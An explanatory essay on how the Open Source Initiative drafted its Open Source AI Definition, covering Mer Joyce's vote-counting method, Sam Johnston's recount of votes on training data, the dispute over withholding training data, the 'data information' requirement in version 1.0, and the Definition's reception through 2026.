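Alongside this work, Joyce and Maffulli answered questions at online town halls, which the OSI held every two weeks from January 2024. Anyone could attend, and anyone could comment on the forum or on the drafts. Draft 0.0.6 came out on 10 March, 0.0.7 in April and 0.0.8 on 29 April. Joyce had announced a near-final "release candidate" for June, but Maffulli was still presenting draft 0.0.9 in mid-September, and version 1.0 came out in October as planned.

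The last event Joyce facilitated before adoption was a two-day workshop in Paris on 10 and 11 October, where 18 experts from 15 countries discussed training data. Their proposals went into a white paper that Alek Tarkowski of the organisation Open Future had drafted in September. The OSI meant the paper to complement the Definition, whose release did not depend on it.

Some companies told the Open Source Initiative (OSI) that the schedule hadn't left them time to get an official position through their own management. When Joyce asked participants for their views that November, nine replied. In the OSI's *Feedback Report*, she recorded praise for the steady pace and for working in public, but also one volunteer's complaint of having worked on "parts" without understanding the whole process. Nine replies are too few to show what most of the 50 or more volunteers thought.

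### Joyce's public statements on AI

Joyce made most of her public statements on AI in 2024, while working for the OSI, and they closely follow its case for the project. In *Defining Open Source AI*, a proposal for a conference talk, she argued that open source had shown the benefit of removing barriers to using and changing software. She wanted the same freedoms for AI so that systems would be accessible, reliable and transparent.

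In her 2024 video interview with TFiR, Joyce gave "open washing", the marketing of proprietary systems as open source, as one reason for a clear standard. She also thought the matter urgent because the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047 were on the way. SB 1047 was a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, a month before the OSI finished the Definition. The EU's AI Act had come into force in August, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Act exempts open source models from some of those rules if they come with a free and open licence, public parameters, and information about their architecture and use. Unlike the Definition, it does not require the training code. The EU had therefore put a looser test into law before the OSI's was ready, much as the OSI's partners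 had feared.

Joyce also emphasized global input, telling Capacity Media that the Definition would affect people around the world and so needed to draw on their views. This argument concerns who is entitled to write a standard and doesn't show that broader input would make the text technically better. She recruited participants with this in mind, but the OSI's board kept the final decision.

In the TFiR interview, Joyce also promoted the draft. She explained its requirements, said the OSI was seeking endorsements from technology companies, and invited the public to comment. Promoting the draft while inviting comments on it was awkward for a facilitator, because critics had to bring their objections to someone who was already arguing for the text.

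Joyce expected the Definition to need regular updates as the technology changed, and called for a maintenance plan. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) board had discussed how to handle revisions as early as January 2024, and after the release the OSI asked its AI committee to suggest changes every quarter. The OSI's *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week* describes a later programme of workshops that will also consider possible revisions.

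## The count of votes on training data

The most contentious question in Joyce's process was whether an AI system can be open source if its developer withholds the data used to train it. Anyone can run and share a model without that data, so the argument was over the freedoms to study and modify it.

Sam Johnston, a volunteer at the open source AI lab Kwaai who posted on the OSI's forum as samj, thought people could do very little of either. His example in *The Missing Third Leg*, a forum post from September 2024, was OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper. OpenAI had released the model's code and parameters under a standard open source licence, but almost none of the training data. Johnston could use Whisper, and had just transcribed all 18 of the OSI's town halls with it, but he couldn't check what had gone into it or change it beyond limited fine-tuning (further training of a finished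 model). Another participant added that if researchers improve the training code but have to retrain on different data, they can't tell whether the code or the data made the new model better.

The OSI argued in *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that nobody writes a model's behaviour into its training data as a programmer writes source code, and that even the model's creators struggle to reproduce the training. It added that people who modify a trained model don't necessarily go back to the original data, but accepted that the data is important for studying a model.

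I think the OSI's case is fairly good for modification and weak for study. Its best example of studying a model, in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), is an experiment on OLMo in which researchers put new information into the training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They needed the full dataset, which the Definition does not require developers to release.

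### From votes to recommendations

In the four working groups, members voted on each component once per freedom, so one member could give a component up to four votes.

Joyce added up the votes from all the groups and calculated µ (mu), the mean number of votes per component. She then sorted the 22 components into five bands, with cutoffs at multiples of µ, according to the OSI's profile of her. If µ were 20, for example, a component with 40 votes would be "required" and one with 30 would be "likely required".

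| Recommendation | Votes | Components | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 2µ or more | 5 | Inference code, model parameters |
| Likely required | 1.5µ to 2µ | 1 | Data preprocessing code |
| Maybe required | µ to 1.5µ | 4 | Training datasets, testing datasets |
| Likely not required | 0.5µ to µ | 5 | Model card, validation datasets |
| Not required | Below 0.5µ | 7 | Data card, technical report |

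Stefano Zacchiroli, an academic at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris and a member of the Llama 2 group, asked Joyce where the definition would set the cutoff for required components. She replied on the Open Source Initiative's forum that draft 0.0.6 required every component rated "likely required" or higher and none rated lower. Her reason was "a pretty big drop-off" in votes between data preprocessing code and the components in the "maybe" band. Training data was just below the cutoff, so the draft did not require it.

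Even when the votes are counted correctly, the method favors components that are somewhat useful for every freedom over those that are essential for one. Suppose all 32 members had agreed that nobody can study a system without its training data, but had thought the data unnecessary for anything else. The data would have received 32 votes, which at a µ of 20 makes it only "likely required". But the Definition promises all four freedoms, so a component indispensable for any one of them ought to be required.

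### The disputed count

Johnston challenged the totals in September 2024, shortly before the OSI was due to announce a release candidate. In *We heard you*, an OSI thread for collecting concerns, he objected that the OSI was using "questionable statistics" to dismiss the votes for training data. Nick Vidal of the OSI answered that training data had received 20 votes. He called Joyce's process and statistics "pretty solid" and asked Johnston to respect her work.

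Johnston then counted the votes by hand from the public spreadsheet and checked them against the groups' reports. He found 28: three from the Llama 2 group, four from Pythia, ten from OpenCV and eleven from BLOOM.

| Needed to | OSI's count | Johnston's count |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 1 | 6 |
| Study | 13 | 15 |
| Modify | 6 | 6 |
| Share | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** | **28** |

The difference of eight came from negative votes. Members of the Llama 2 group could vote −1 to say that a component was unnecessary, while the other three groups could only vote for it or leave it blank. When Joyce added up the groups' votes, each −1 cancelled a vote in favour from somebody else, often in another group. Johnston compared this to one voter tearing up another's ballot.

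Some participants suspected that Meta, which had two employees in the Llama 2 group, had exploited the flaw. Johnston's figures don't really support this. He counted 92 negative votes across all the components, more than half of them from one member who did not work for Meta. He also doubted that the group had understood the effect of its negative votes.

Vidal discussed the analysis with Joyce and Maffulli and then posted Joyce's explanation in *We heard you*. Her team had dropped the negative option after the Llama 2 group because it seemed to make voting more complicated. "It's really no more than that," she said. Vidal wrote that Johnston was right, that the OSI should not have added up votes collected by different methods, and that every −1 should count as zero. Vidal apologised for the mistake. Johnston accepted the explanation, said he had assumed good faith, and apologised for pushing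 so hard.

### Whether the correction changes the result

In its final report, the Open Source Initiative wrote that it had removed the negative votes, tabulated the rest again and got the same results. Johnston's published totals allow a rough check of this for training data. (The arithmetic below uses his list, but neither he nor the OSI is responsible for it.)

His totals add up to 529 votes for 27 components, so µ is about 19.6. "Likely required" then starts at about 29.4 votes and "required" at about 39.2. With 28 votes, training data is still a "maybe". The OSI's conclusion holds, but two more votes would have made training data "likely required".

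The margin is wider on Joyce's list of 22 components. Johnston listed separately some items that Joyce had combined, such as training code and test code. Combining them raises µ to about 24 and the threshold for "likely required" to about 36.

The combined list also weakens another of his arguments, that the OSI required training, validation and testing code even though it had only 25 votes, fewer than training data. His list has three further entries for training code, validation code and test code, with 21 votes between them, which brings the total to 46. That fits Vidal's remark that this component had roughly double the votes of training data.

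Johnston's strongest numerical argument was that developers often treat training and testing data as one thing. He calculated that merging them would add four votes, for a total of 32, and said this made the data "required". But 32 is well short of the 39.2 needed for that band under Joyce's system. The merged data would be "likely required" on Johnston's longer list, and draft 0.0.6 included everything in that band, but it would still be a "maybe" on Joyce's shorter list. The category therefore depends on how finely someone divides the list, not on how much anyone needs the data.

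The drop-off that Joyce gave as her reason remains in the corrected figures. Data preprocessing code has 35 votes and training data has 28, a wider gap than any other on her list except the one below the top component. Johnston looked for a less arbitrary cut-off with k-means clustering, which sorts numbers into a chosen number of groups around their averages. With two groups, training data landed in the upper one, but so did usage documentation and the research paper. With three, it landed in the middle. He preferred two because the decision was yes or no, which is a sensible reason, but the number of groups was still his choice.

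### What the vote could decide

Zacchiroli had raised a different objection in March, before anyone noticed the error. Commenting on *A new draft of the Open Source AI Definition*, he looked only at the freedom to study. Four of the five Pythia participants, five of the nine in the BLOOM group and four of the nine in the OpenCV group had said people needed the training data for this. He concluded that the members were divided and had not reached a consensus to make the data optional.

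By September he thought the details of the count did not matter. He wrote in *We heard you* that voting was a poor way to decide a complex technical matter, and that leaving out the data was a political decision the OSI was entitled to make. He thought the draft was potentially a good definition, but of something that should have a more modest name than "open source AI". He asked the OSI not to present the decision as a consensus of the working groups.

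Maffulli agreed that there had been no consensus. In *We heard you*, he wrote that the process was "not supposed to be democratic" and that it was meant to include a wide range of interests. The split vote had only supplied a working hypothesis that requiring the code for training and data preparation, plus full details of the data, would keep out obviously closed systems. The system reviews suggested that it would. Pythia still passed, although its dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States. Maffulli also noticed that the developers who released this code tended to release their data.

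That is a reasonable way to use a rough vote, and the OSI's final report likewise describes the line as arbitrary. But the OSI was less careful in its FAQ, where it wrote that "the community" had concluded, through the co-design process, what people need in order to modify an AI system. The votes put training code and preprocessing code ahead of training data, but as Maffulli had acknowledged, they don't show that the community had settled the matter.

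Johnston thought no vote could settle the training data question, however well Joyce counted. "You can't vote butter out of a pound cake," he wrote, and still have it work as a pound cake. He preferred the "rough consensus" of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Under that rule, a majority can override an objection only after the group has considered it properly and found that other issues outweigh it. He thought the OSI had never done this for training data.

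Johnston was right that counting votes can't establish what someone needs to study a model. But the OSI also had to decide how much difficulty in studying a model to accept so that the Definition could include, say, medical systems trained on private records. That is a choice about the Definition's purpose, and Zacchiroli's word "political" describes it better than "technical".

Karsten Wade, who had reviewed Grok for the OSI, proposed a compromise with two labels, "D+" for systems released with their data and "D−" for those without. Zacchiroli hoped for something similar. Johnston wanted D+ as the default but suggested names such as "Open Source AI Lite" for systems without data. The OSI kept a single label. Maffulli later explained in *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) that the OSI treats open source as a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't.

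### What version 1.0 requires

Version 1.0 requires "data information", a detailed description of the training data, in place of the data itself. This clause became stricter during drafting. Draft 0.0.6 required details of the datasets, their origin, and how the developer had selected and cleaned them. An early critic in *The data requirement* called this just a transparency rule and suggested requiring enough information to replicate the whole dataset. The Open Source Initiative didn't go that far, but it added a test in draft 0.0.8. As its *Explaining the concept of Data information* sets out, a skilled person must be able to use the information to recreate a "substantially equivalent system" with the same or similar data.

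That test stayed in the final text with slightly different wording. According to JD Supra's *Opening up about AI*, developers must also provide a complete description of all the training data and list which data is publicly available, which can be obtained from third parties, and where to get both. They must release the code too, including the code for processing and filtering data (BigDATAwire, 2024).

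The OSI's main argument for this approach is legal. A hospital's patients may let a developer train a model on their records but not let anyone publish them. With a good enough description of the data, another hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. European copyright law also permits some training on protected works without permitting redistribution. Large datasets nearly always contain some copyrighted material by accident, and the OSI did not want a model to lose its open source status when such material was discovered.

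A strict rule could also have excluded almost every model. One forum participant pointed out that Pythia's published dataset contained material without an open licence, so requiring openly licensed data would have disqualified even Pythia. This is a good objection to requiring open licences, but it doesn't apply to Johnston's request, which was for access to the data under any licence or none.

The OSI also argued that developers could take a system, remove its non-public data and retrain it on public data. A reply on the OSI's forum noted that developers can't remove data from a dataset they don't have. They could build a new dataset from the listed public sources, but training on it would produce a different model, which might not turn out similar. The OSI does not certify individual systems, and checking whether a data description is good enough would be expensive because the obvious way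 is to rebuild the system.

It is not entirely clear whether a developer may withhold data they could legally publish. In its FAQ, the OSI says freely shareable data "must be shared". But the final text, as lawyers and journalists have quoted it, requires only descriptions and lists, and Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) interpreted it as not requiring the data. In September 2025, the OSI said developers must provide the data, or detailed information when they can't distribute it. A year later, it presented the two as alternatives, without that condition.

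### Reception since the release

The Definition had substantial support when it came out. Its endorsers at launch included the Mozilla Foundation, Bloomberg, the Linux company SUSE and EleutherAI. Zacchiroli also endorsed it, despite his view of the vote. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* argued that the OSI was well placed to extend open source to AI, partly because many AI developers already saw themselves as open source developers.

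Developers of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system whose guidelines were the basis for the original Open Source Definition, were among the critics. In *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, posted to a Debian mailing list just before the release, one of them argued that hidden training data protects a monopoly, because if a model started producing advertisements, only its maker could find the cause and train a clean version. "No data, no trust," the developer wrote, and asked whether Debian needed a general resolution, a vote of all its developers, to set its own rule. The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024) reported that Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy was also discontented and wrote of "substantial acrimony".

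Two prominent critics had not changed their minds when FOSS Force interviewed them a year later. Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry group OpenUK and once sat on the OSI's board, thought the existing software definition was enough. She thought a second one had encouraged others to invent their own, and cited a report sponsored by Meta that did so. She would rather define openness separately for software, data and models, and OpenUK avoids the phrase "open source AI" where it can.

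Bruce Perens, who co-founded the OSI and wrote the original Open Source Definition, observed that companies were still calling closed systems open source and that most AI vendors, especially Meta, had not accepted the OSI's authority. This fairly describes the Definition's limited influence, but a stricter text that the OSI could not enforce would have the same problem. Perens also argued that people who use an AI that remembers conversations become contributors to it, and may not want to publish what they told it. That seems to be more of a problem for particular services than for models that people download and run themselves.

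The OSI conceded in 2025 that many people still used "open source AI" for models released with only their parameters. It also pointed to encouraging signs, such as EleutherAI's openly licensed Common Pile dataset and the OLMo models.

In 2026 the OSI reopened the discussion under a new executive director, Duane O'Brien. In *OSI brings the State of the Source to All Things Open 2026*, Vidal (2026) announced an October meeting with Duke University on putting the Definition into practice. *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes small gatherings the OSI planned in Raleigh and Barcelona that month to discuss the Definition's future. These follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but may not reveal who said it. In Joyce's working groups, by contrast, members had put their initials beside their votes on a public spreadsheet. In November the OSI reported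 that it had held the first of these gatherings. On 1 December 2026, the version of the Definition listed on the OSI's website was still 1.0.
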